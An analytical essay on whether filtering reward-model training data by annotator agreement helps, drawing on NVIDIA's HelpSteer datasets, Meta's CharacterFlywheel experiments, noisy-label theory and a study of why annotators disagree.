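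RM-Bench and JudgeBench leave more room to detect an effect of filtering, but the main text of the HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports no test of the filter on either. Wang and colleagues compare models trained on different parts of the dataset. Weighted kappa was lowest for the multilingual tasks, yet the model trained only on those scored highest on RM-Bench, at 82.4%. Kappa was highest for code, and the model trained only on code scored lowest, at 73.5%. On JudgeBench, the code model scored higher than the multilingual model, 72.0% to 69.4%. The parts differ in their prompts, size and annotators, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement, but it does show that a developer should not choose between datasets by their kappa.

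### Meta's experiment with unanimous labels

Meta tested agreement filtering while developing models that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For *CharacterFlywheel*, researchers sampled pairs of responses from user traffic and had three annotators judge each pair independently by how engaging the responses were. They made three training sets from the same annotations:

- **Unanimous:** only pairs on which all three annotators agreed
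- **All annotations:** every pair with all three labels, including those that conflict
- **One random label:** every pair once, with the label of one annotator chosen at random

They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. The pointwise model is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that scores each response separately. The pairwise model reads both responses together and predicts which is better. They then tested the models on held-out pairs, once with a random annotator's label for each pair and once using only the unanimous pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

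| Training data | Pointwise, random labels | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, random labels | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without this training | 59.01 | 66.84 | 59.10 | 67.08 |
| Unanimous | 59.02 | 70.86 | 60.60 | 72.87 |
| All annotations | 58.94 | 70.59 | 61.50 | 72.08 |
| One random label | 60.18 | 70.96 | 60.70 | 72.50 |

The unanimous training set comes first in only one of the four columns. Its largest lead over another training set is 0.79 points, and its largest deficit is 1.16. The researchers report no set sizes, repeated runs or margins of error, but one result in the table suggests that differences of about a point mean little. The pointwise model did worse when trained on all three labels than on one picked at random, by 0.37 points on the unanimous pairs and 1.24 on the random labels. There is no obvious reason why discarding two thirds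 of the labels should help, so chance is a likely explanation.

The researchers conclude that single annotations can train a good reward model, because the model learns the common pattern in many noisy labels. They add that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement. This caveat matters for helpfulness, which can depend on factual accuracy. Annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a character's joke is engaging, but an annotator who misjudges whether a response gives the right date for a battle adds only noise.

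The result offers some support for filtering. If the trained models did no worse than chance on the split pairs, the scores imply that fewer than half of the pairs were unanimous, so the filtered set would have matched the others with fewer than half as many pairs. But Meta needed three annotations of every pair to find the unanimous ones, while the set with one random label could have been built with a third as many annotations.

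For its image-generation feature, Meta did keep only data with high consensus. Annotators had to agree on whether a picture was appropriate at that point in the conversation and whether its instructions captured the context. The researchers considered this task highly subjective too, but they don't report testing whether the filter helped.

### How a filtered test set can flatter a filtered training set

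The baseline in Meta's experiment scores about 8 points higher on the unanimous test pairs, which are easier and have fewer accidental labels. The researchers recommend using such pairs for testing because random labels hid most of the improvement from training. Such test sets are a reasonable way to measure whether a model has learned anything, but they can mislead someone deciding whether to filter the training data.

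The trouble is that a filtered test leaves out the pairs on which filtered training is most likely to do badly. Take an invented test of 100 pairs, of which 40 are unanimous and 60 are split two to one. One reward model has trained only on unanimous pairs and the other on everything:

| Test | Trained on unanimous pairs | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs only | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
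| Majority choice on split pairs | 30 of 60 (50%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Majority choice on all pairs | 62% | 69% |
| Individual annotations on all pairs | 62% | 63% |

The model trained on filtered data leads by 5 points on the unanimous pairs but trails by 7 points on the majority choices for all pairs. A developer who ran only the first test would conclude that filtering helps, even though the model learned nothing from the non-unanimous pairs, which make up most of the data.

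Something like this may have happened to Meta's pointwise model. Training on unanimous pairs raised its accuracy on the unanimous test by 4 points but left its accuracy on random labels unchanged. If a third of the test pairs were unanimous, the gain on those pairs should have raised accuracy on random labels by about 1.3 points. The model may have become worse on the split pairs, or the test may have been too small to detect a change of that size. Noisy labels can't be the whole reason, since they should shrink an improvement, not remove it. Four of the six trained models gained between 1.2 and 2.4 points on random labels.

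Shared biases cause a similar problem. If annotators all like emojis, the reward model learns to score responses with emojis higher, which raises its accuracy on a test set filtered the same way. Meta tries to prevent this in its main pipeline by discarding pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, regardless of annotator agreement.

RewardBench resembles a filtered test set because every item has one accepted answer. It can show that the HelpSteer2-Preference filter helps on clear cases, but a model's score does not fall if it handles divisive questions badly. In Meta's experiment, filtering brought hardly any benefit even on the test that should favour it, which makes the result more convincing than the random-label scores alone would.

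### Majority votes against individual annotations

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their reward models on every annotator's label, including the conflicting ones. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct models on either aggregated labels or all the individual annotations, then tested them on 500 held-out examples from each dataset. Their HelpSteer2 data included the tasks that NVIDIA had removed for disagreement.

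| Dataset and model | Aggregated labels | All annotations |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Bradley-Terry | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley-Terry | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| HelpSteer2, regression | 66.9% | 67.5% |

Aggregation is slightly ahead in two comparisons and slightly behind in the third. Zhang and colleagues describe nearly all their models as comparable in accuracy, including most of those designed to predict disagreement. With 500 examples, each figure could easily be off by a point or two, so even the 1.5-point gap on MultiPref is weak evidence for aggregation.

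This is roughly what one should expect, because a majority label and the individual annotations behind it favour the same response. They differ mainly in how far apart they push the two scores, which accuracy does not measure. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley-Terry model trained on aggregated labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on all annotations.

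The experiment tests only part of NVIDIA's filtering. Aggregation removes minority opinions from the labels but keeps every task, so it is more like keeping the three closest annotations than removing tasks with a wide spread. The results agree with NVIDIA's own on keeping the closest annotations. Using all the annotations lowered the HelpSteer2-Preference model's score by only 0.4 points, no more than the loss of 42 prompts.

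### From the reward model to the language model

Developers want a better reward model because they hope it will train a better language model. None of these experiments tested whether it does, and assuming so from a reward model's benchmark scores would be risky. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used three reward models to train the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, by reinforcement learning. MT Bench, Arena Hard and WildBench measure the quality of the resulting models' answers.

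| Reward model | RM-Bench | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original language model) | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| English parts of HelpSteer3-Preference | 79.9 | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 70.7 | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

The multilingual reward model scored almost 12 points higher on RM-Bench than the older Nemotron model, but the language model trained with it was worse on all three measures. Factors other than reward model quality could explain this. Each language model was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's training set, and the language models that graded the answers may have favoured the long, formatted responses that RM-Bench penalises. Even so, if a reward model with a 12-point lead can produce a worse language model, a developer can infer very little about the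 resulting language model from a gain of 1.4 points on RewardBench.

Meta could check its reward models against the behaviour of real users. In tests on user traffic, its reward model scored the twelfth version of the chat model above the previous one 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. When Meta released that version to a random group of users, their engagement depth fell by 2.9%. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes the failure to training too hard against the reward model, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

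## When are fewer, cleaner labels worth more than many noisy ones?

Fewer, cleaner labels are worth more when errors cluster in tasks or annotators that a developer can identify, or when the reward model memorises wrong labels instead of averaging them out. If every annotation is equally likely to be wrong, a developer usually learns more by labelling as many tasks as possible once each.

How to spend an annotation budget and what to discard afterwards are separate questions, and they can have different answers. Skywork AI started with 40 million existing pairs, so it mainly had to decide which to discard. NVIDIA had to pay for every extra opinion in HelpSteer2.

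### What 30,000 annotations can buy

In a hypothetical example, a developer can afford 30,000 annotations, each a choice between two responses. Annotators pick the better response 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and all tasks are equally hard. The developer could collect one label for each of 30,000 tasks, or three for each of 10,000 tasks. With three labels, the majority is right with probability $0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. All three annotators agree on 37% of tasks, and they are right on 92.7% of those.

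A rough measure of the information in $n$ labels with accuracy $p$ is

$$n(2p-1)^2$$

If 100 labels are 70% accurate, the 30 wrong ones cancel out 30 of the right ones, leaving a net 40 correct labels. In general, $n$ labels with accuracy $p$ leave a net $n(2p-1)$. Random variation in the total grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the signal is about $\sqrt{n}(2p-1)$ times as large as the noise. Squaring this ratio gives roughly the number of perfect labels that would be as useful for training, which is about 16 in this example.

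| Strategy | Labels | Accuracy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotation per task | 30,000 | 70% | about 4,800 |
| Majority of three | 10,000 | 78.4% | about 3,230 |
| Unanimous tasks only | 3,700 | 92.7% | about 2,700 |

Single labels do much better, so agreement filtering wastes money when noise is uniform and independent. It also discards useful labels the developer has already paid for. When three equally good annotators split two to one, the majority is right exactly as often as a single annotator, here 70% of the time. The 6,300 labels the filter discards are therefore as accurate as those in the first row. Keeping them at a lower weight would raise the information from 2,700 to about 3,700.

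The measure undervalues very clean labels. Another measure, the expected log-likelihood ratio, ranks unanimous labels above plain majority labels but still ranks single labels highest.

Real annotators may be more than 70% accurate. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, and every comparison had one right answer, each was right about 84% of the time. At that accuracy, single labels carry nearly twice as much information as majority labels.

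### When does a second opinion pay?

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) added random errors to the labels of 12 datasets and compared relabelling existing examples with adding new ones. They found that the better choice depends partly on how much the model has already learned. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and labels that were 60% accurate, relabelling improved the classifier more. With 50 examples and 80% accuracy, adding new examples was better. Once a model has enough examples, another one adds little, and wrong labels limit its accuracy more.

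Collecting several labels per example is more worthwhile when tasks are expensive to prepare. With labels that were 60% accurate and examples that cost three times as much as a label, Sheng and colleagues found that five labels per example beat one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other. In the 30,000-annotation example, majority labels overtake single labels once preparing a task costs about as much as one annotation, and unanimous labels do so once it costs about twice as much as one annotation. HelpSteer2's tasks were probably cheap to prepare, since most prompts came from ShareGPT and language models wrote 94% of the responses. Prompts written by doctors would cost more.

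*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) analyses a fixed budget with unlimited free examples. In its theorem, the number of annotations needed for the guarantee grows with $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the error rate. This factor, which also appears in the information measure, means that a 30% error rate requires about six times as many annotations as perfect labels. The guarantee is strongest with one label per example if annotators are at least 82.5% accurate. Annotators in the example are only 70% accurate, so the theorem does not settle that case.

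In experiments by Khetan and colleagues, single labels worked better than repeated ones at much lower accuracy, but this depended on the training method. They trained a model on the noisy labels, estimated each annotator's reliability by comparing their answers with the model's predictions, and retrained with those estimates as weights. They tested this on 50,000 images with simulated annotators, about a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed. Their method did best with one label per image, whereas a standard method improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. However, their method needs many answers from each annotator. The simulated annotators gave 500 each, while HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators averaged about 128.

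Evidence from language tasks also favours single labels. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared 12,000 single labels with 4,000 majority-of-three labels on four tasks, including detecting offensive language and answering questions. Single labels gave better results with every model tested. On offensive language, the average score was 81.5 with single labels and 80.4 with majority labels. Using the datasets' final, cleaned labels for all 12,000 examples raised the score only to 82.0, so noise in the single labels had little effect on it.

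They also tested a compromise:

1. Collect one label for each of 10,000 examples and train a model.
2. Find the 1,000 examples whose labels the model fits worst.
3. Collect two more labels for each of those and take the majority.
4. Train the model further on the corrected data.

This approach used the same 12,000 annotations and scored 81.6, slightly above single labels. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 59.1 against 58.7. The gains are small, but *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) likewise argues that checking likely errors is more effective than checking at random. HelpSteer2 also assigned extra annotators to disputed tasks, but only after paying three people to judge every task.

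In object detection, *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) found that repeated annotations did not always help but could be worthwhile on a tight budget. For chat data, the closest evidence is Meta's experiment, in which reward models trained on one random label per pair performed about as well as those trained on unanimous labels.

### When errors cluster

Suppose accuracy still averages 70%, but annotators are right 90% of the time on half the tasks and guess on the other half. They then split two to one on three quarters of the tasks where they guess and on about a quarter of the others. On the split tasks, the majority is right only 61% of the time. Using every majority label gives about 2,230 units of information, while keeping only unanimous tasks gives about 2,700. In this case, filtering improves the data if the developer has already collected three labels per task.

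It still doesn't justify collecting three annotations per task in the first place, because 30,000 single labels would again be worth about 4,800. The single labels include just as many guesses, but the guesses mostly cancel out, and the same budget covers three times as many good tasks.

Now suppose the errors come from particular annotators instead. Half the annotators are right 90% of the time, and the other half guess. If the developer assigns people to tasks at random, each annotation is again right 70% of the time, so filtering tasks works no better than it did under uniform noise. Removing the guessers works far better because it leaves 15,000 single labels with 90% accuracy. These are worth about 9,600 error-free labels, twice the information in the full dataset.

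This is the best case for fewer, cleaner labels, but it assumes that the developer knows which annotators are guessing. The results of Fleisig and colleagues suggest that agreement alone would not reliably identify them.

### Models that memorise mistakes

The calculations so far assume that wrong labels cancel out, but a large model can memorise them, especially if it sees the same data many times. Chen and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models fit correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. Stopping training early therefore gives some protection. NVIDIA trained its original HelpSteer2 reward models for only two passes over the data and selected the versions with the lowest validation loss, which should have limited memorisation.

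Reward models can tolerate a lot of random noise. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels in several preference datasets and found that accuracy held up until 30–40% of them were wrong. The models did become less confident, with predicted probabilities moving towards 0.5. Random reversals narrow the gap between a Bradley-Terry model's two scores, but the better response still scores higher as long as most labels are right.

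A developer who knows the error rate can correct for it without discarding anything. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. If annotators reverse each label with probability $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

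where $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ is the ordinary loss and $\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)$ is the loss with the label reversed. With 30% errors, the two losses get weights of 1.75 and −0.75. With 45% errors, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so a few unlucky labels can have a huge effect. At 50% the formula breaks down, since the labels contain no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise at 5–20%, where the correction is fairly stable.

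This version assumes the same error rate for every item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error probability for each item, which suits clustered errors better. But its guarantee that these estimates converge quickly assumes the reward model is accurate at the start, and a developer with noisy labels may not have an accurate one.

### How noisy are public datasets?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets:

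| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged as wrong | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The percentages come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that a model's predictions confidently contradict. The paper doesn't report any manual check of the flagged labels and gives little detail about the program's setup. The percentages therefore show how hard the labels were to predict, which is not quite the same as how many are wrong. SHP infers preferences from Reddit votes, and a model that couldn't predict those votes at all might contradict about half of them. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which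 could be consistently wrong and still have few labels flagged.

The method also suits some datasets better than others. Pan and colleagues work with scores for single responses, which HelpSteer has. In HH-RLHF, a worker only chose the better of two responses, so if both were poor, the chosen one may look mislabeled when the model is given it alone. For the datasets in their training experiments, they also reduced the scores to high or low, which hides smaller errors. If they did the same for these estimates, a HelpSteer response that deserves a 0 but got a 2 would probably not count as wrong.

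Other evidence also suggests that HH-RLHF is noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its workers only about 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the workers were wrong about 37% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was wrong about 25% of the time. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that models trained on HH-RLHF lost confidence faster than most when errors were added to the data, which suggests that the dataset had more errors to begin with.

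Pan and colleagues then tested a filter that removes labels conflicting with those of similar responses. After they reversed 20% of HelpSteer's labels, the filter cut a reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. It worked best when it removed about as many labels as they had reversed, a number that nobody knows for real data. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with ranking. A model that perfectly fits the noisy labels predicts 0.8 for a response whose true label is 1. That adds to the squared error, but the response still ranks above the bad ones.

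### Four datasets, one base model

In the June 2024 HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 70B on four datasets and compared the reward models on RewardBench. Later models have scored far higher, but these results are often the first evidence people see for small, clean datasets.

| Training data | Labels | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
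| HelpSteer2 | Ratings from at least three people, filtered | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | Merged rankings by volunteers | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Choices by crowdworkers | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | One rating per response | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 pairs, yet it beats the original HelpSteer, with its 37,120 singly rated responses, by almost 23 points. It would be easy to credit the filter, but NVIDIA changed nearly everything else between the two datasets as well:

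- **Prompts:** HelpSteer consists of business tasks such as summarising a document, with an average prompt of about 2,500 characters. HelpSteer2's prompts are mostly conversations, average about 700 characters and cover a wide range of topics.
- **Responses:** One 43-billion-parameter model wrote the HelpSteer responses. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used several generations of its own models, Mixtral and human writers.
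- **Annotation:** NVIDIA also changed the guidelines, the pool of annotators and the order in which they rated responses.

Safety and Reasoning account for about four fifths of the gap. HelpSteer's model scored close to chance in both, which would be surprising if noisy labels were the main problem, since reward models can usually tolerate quite a lot of noise. Its training data probably contained too few relevant examples.

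The training set-up may also have helped HelpSteer2 a little, because Wang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for their HelpSteer2 models and used the same settings for the other datasets. They also report that the four models scored between 66.5 and 68.8 on RewardBench's optional "Prior Sets", which come from older preference datasets. The HelpSteer2 model scored lowest.

Pan and colleagues estimated HelpSteer's noise at under 4% and HH-RLHF's at 39%, yet the HH-RLHF model scored almost 8 points higher, so their noise estimates don't explain the ranking either. NVIDIA's later test on HelpSteer2-Preference is much better evidence about filtering because it kept the tasks and annotators the same. The difference in that test was only 1.4 points.

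### What is lost with the close calls

An agreement filter removes some kinds of task more often than others. Suppose a developer keeps only tasks on which three annotators agree. The filter removes 14% of tasks on which 95% of people would prefer the same response, 48% of those on which 80% would, and 72% of those on which 60% would. An 80% preference is still a clear one. Both responses might explain a tax rule correctly, but one might include a useful example that some annotators don't notice. The filter therefore leaves many comparisons between good and bad answers in the training data, but fewer between a good answer and a slightly better one.

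Reward models often have to compare decent answers with each other. For example, when a developer generates 16 answers with one language model and uses a reward model to pick the best, most of the answers may be decent. A reward model that has learned mainly to reject bad answers might choose among the decent ones by length or formatting.

A Bradley-Terry model also stops learning much from clear cases fairly soon. The gradient of its loss has magnitude $1-\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's lead in score. This is 0.5 at a lead of 0 but only 0.018 at a lead of 4. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found a similar effect in practice. When a reward model was trained only on the strongest preferences, its training loss quickly fell to almost 0 and it learned surface patterns.

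The same study found that the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength made the reward model worse, and that reversing their labels helped. The researchers treat these pairs as mislabelled rather than close, so the finding doesn't necessarily support removing close calls. Agreement between three annotators doesn't separate mislabelled pairs from close ones very well, since a careless mistake on an easy pair and an honest split on a hard one can both produce a two-to-one vote. In the earlier work on summaries, labels that annotators gave with low confidence still improved the reward model.

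Pairs of responses that are close in quality take more annotations to label well. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) includes a noise model in which errors become more likely as the difference between responses shrinks. By the measure used above, it takes 100 annotations with 55% accuracy to match one perfect label, but fewer than two with 90% accuracy. A developer on a small budget may reasonably concentrate on clear cases, but one who needs fine distinctions should collect more annotations on the close pairs instead of deleting them.

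NVIDIA's filter for ratings loses less information about near-ties than its filter for choices. If annotators give both responses a 3, the task stays in HelpSteer2, and a regression model learns that the responses are about equally good. HelpSteer2-Preference leaves out near-ties, but NVIDIA's best model from that project had trained on the ratings first, which may be one reason it performed well without them.

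## Is disagreement between annotators error or difference of taste?

Disagreement between annotators is partly error and partly difference of taste, and nobody has measured the proportions well. In the most detailed study, researchers attributed most disagreement to taste and to prompts with more than one reasonable reading, but they inferred these causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators. Even if they are right, a developer may still have good reason to filter, depending on whether the annotators are there to apply the developer's standards or to show what people want.

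### The individual annotations

NVIDIA released HelpSteer2 with averaged ratings and without the tasks that failed its filter. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations and published them. Three of these researchers, including the HelpSteer2 paper's lead author, had helped build the dataset, so the study is partly a re-examination of the filter by people who designed it.

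*ResponseRank* also used MultiPref, and reports that it has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. Four annotators rated each pair, two with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. They could rate one response slightly or significantly better, or call the pair a tie, which they did about a quarter of the time. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268.

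Zhang and colleagues derived preferences for the roughly 12,000 pairs in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data by subtracting one response's helpfulness rating from the other's. They counted a difference of 1 point as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. Weighted kappa for these differences was 0.389, whereas NVIDIA had found a kappa of 0.489, also before filtering, when annotators chose between the responses directly. The scales differ, but subtraction combines the errors in two ratings, so it probably accounts for some of the extra disagreement.

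A pair has diverging preferences if annotators prefer different responses and at least one of them does so by more than a slight margin. Preferences diverge in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

Even such a strong conflict can pass NVIDIA's filter, as in this invented example:

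| Annotator | Helpfulness of response 1 | Helpfulness of response 2 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | Response 1, significantly |
| B | 2 | 4 | Response 2, significantly |
| C | 3 | 3 | None |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | None |

Neither response has a spread above 2, so the task stays in the dataset, with labels that make the two responses look equally good. Many real tasks must have been kept in the same way. About 2,900 of the 12,000 pairs diverge, but the released dataset is only about 1,300 pairs smaller than the unfiltered one. Even if all the missing pairs diverged, more than half of the diverging pairs remain in HelpSteer2 with their disagreement averaged out.

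Mistakes could produce similar disagreement rates, so the rates alone don't show that people want different things. If every task had a right answer and each annotator missed it 10% of the time, the annotators would split on 27% of tasks with three annotators and 34% with four. Requiring a significant preference would not exclude many of these splits, since annotators who got an easy task right would often express one. MultiPref's higher rate may be partly due to its fourth annotator.

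The "unfiltered" HelpSteer2 annotations have probably been through some cleaning. Zhang and colleagues write that roughly 1,000 annotators judged an average of 75 examples each. That makes about 75,000 annotations, or three for each of the 24,000 responses. The original total was about 128,000, and the missing annotations probably include work that Scale AI rejected. If so, much of the careless work had already been removed, and 24% of pairs still diverged.

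### What did they disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
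| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. A longer answer often has more headings and technical detail, so verbosity, format and complexity tend to occur together.

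Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is a better gift. One response is a 356-word list of factors to consider, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Someone shopping for a present might reasonably want either. Earlier research found that annotators favour long responses on average, but here individuals differed in how long a response they wanted.

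Another MultiPref user wanted a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Both responses are nonsense verse about beans, and choosing between them is clearly a matter of taste. Adding more annotators would probably show only which poem is more popular.

Annotators can also disagree because a prompt is underspecified. A HelpSteer2 user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response introduces itself as a server for PostgreSQL, a database program, and describes its strengths. The other displays a command prompt. The annotators who disagreed about these responses may have had identical tastes but guessed differently about what the user meant, which the user presumably knew. Some disagreements about complexity seem similar. Someone who has overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" might ask what it means. Whether the answer should mention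 the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics depends on how much physics that person knows, which the annotators cannot tell.

Refusals cause much more disagreement in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's collection of harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says there are none, and the other begins to list some. People who disagree about this are disagreeing about ethics, which is more serious than a difference of taste.

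The errors are often matters of fact. In one HelpSteer2 task, the user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, meaning a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who knows the mathematics would mark it down, but one who doesn't might well be impressed by the confident explanation. Averaging their ratings makes little sense, and a majority of non-specialists could easily outvote the specialist.

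### How strong is the evidence for taste?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator errors. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements.

To check the categories, three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is decent agreement for a task with ten overlapping categories. It suggests that the researchers noticed the same differences between the responses, but those differences may not be what influenced the annotators.

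The percentages in the table are also rough. The paper doesn't make clear whether they come from the 100 pairs or the 50. If they come from the 50, the 38% for verbosity could be 13 points too high or too low.

A bigger problem is that the list has no category for a careless annotator. The "errors" in the table are faults in the responses, such as the advice about the sieve. If someone had misread the question about necklaces or clicked the wrong button, the researchers would still have seen that one response had 356 words and the other 53, and would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The study's conclusion about annotator error therefore follows largely from its choice of categories.

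Zhang and colleagues categorised only diverging pairs, and a comparison with agreed pairs would have helped. Two language models rarely write answers of the same length and format, so many pairs on which annotators agree must differ in style too. If 40% of agreed pairs also had a noticeable difference in length, finding one in 38% or 44% of diverging pairs would not help explain why annotators disagreed, but if only 10% did, the case for taste would be much stronger.

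NVIDIA's figures are some evidence that disagreement about facts matters more than the table suggests, at least in the most disputed tasks. When NVIDIA removed tasks because annotators disagreed about helpfulness, agreement on correctness rose almost as much as agreement on helpfulness, so annotators who differed widely on helpfulness usually differed widely on correctness too. If they had disagreed only about length and headings, agreement on correctness should have risen much less. But an annotator who likes a response may rate it highly on everything, including correctness, without checking the facts, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

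Individual annotators' habits would be better evidence. An annotator who prefers short answers should prefer them across many prompts, whereas careless mistakes should form no such pattern. MultiPref's annotators judged about 225 pairs each, which is probably enough to look for such patterns. Finding them would also help separate settled tastes from preferences people make up on the spot and would not repeat.

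### Reward models pick a side

Whatever causes the disagreement, a reward model trained in the usual way does not seem to reflect it in its scores. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and measured the gap between their scores for the two responses in each pair. If a model captured the disagreement, that gap should be close to zero when annotators are divided, or at least smaller than on pairs where annotators agree.

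For the regression model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels, the average gaps on the five-point scale were as follows:

| Type of pair | Average gap between scores |
|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a preference | 1.57 |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.86 |

"Agree" here means that nobody preferred the response the majority rejected, though some may have called the pair a tie.

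The gap on ties is a better baseline than 0, since any imperfect model will score two equally good responses somewhat differently. Measured from that baseline, the diverging pairs lie about halfway between ties and agreed preferences, so the model treats them a little differently. But the gap is larger when annotators have significant preferences on both sides, which is the opposite of what one would want. If two annotators rate response 1 two points higher and a third rates it two points lower, the average difference is only 0.67. A model that had learned to recognise such pairs would predict a gap closer to 0.67 than to 1.34.

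The researchers report the same general problem for their Bradley-Terry models and for two large published reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. They also tested whether a small gap could detect strongly diverging pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model's gap is smaller on a random strongly diverging pair than on a random pair from the comparison group. A detector no better than chance scores 0.5.

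| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.494 | – |
| Nemotron | 0.400 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all annotations | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated labels | – | 0.488 |
| Regression, all annotations | – | 0.481 |

Every model does slightly worse than chance. Nemotron, which NVIDIA trained on the fully filtered HelpSteer2-Preference data, does worst, with a larger gap on the strongly diverging pair in about 60% of comparisons. The filter may not be the cause, because Nemotron also differs from the others in size, training loss and data.

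These scores may exaggerate the problem slightly. The regression model's average gap is smaller on strongly diverging pairs than on agreed preferences, so an AUROC below 0.5 is surprising. One explanation is that the comparison group included ties, where the models' gaps are smallest. A model that scored ties correctly would then look worse at detecting divergence. Either way, a small gap isn't useful for detecting disagreement between annotators.

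Training on every annotation, including the minority's, made little difference. The model could still give each response only one score, which can't show that some people love the response and others hate it. Distributional reward models are meant to fix this by predicting a range of scores.

Favoring one side of a disagreement does no harm when a developer only needs one acceptable answer about necklaces. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where a language model produces many answers and learns from their scores. If the reward model scores the 356-word answer well above the 53-word one, the language model learns to write long answers for everyone, including the people who preferred the short one.

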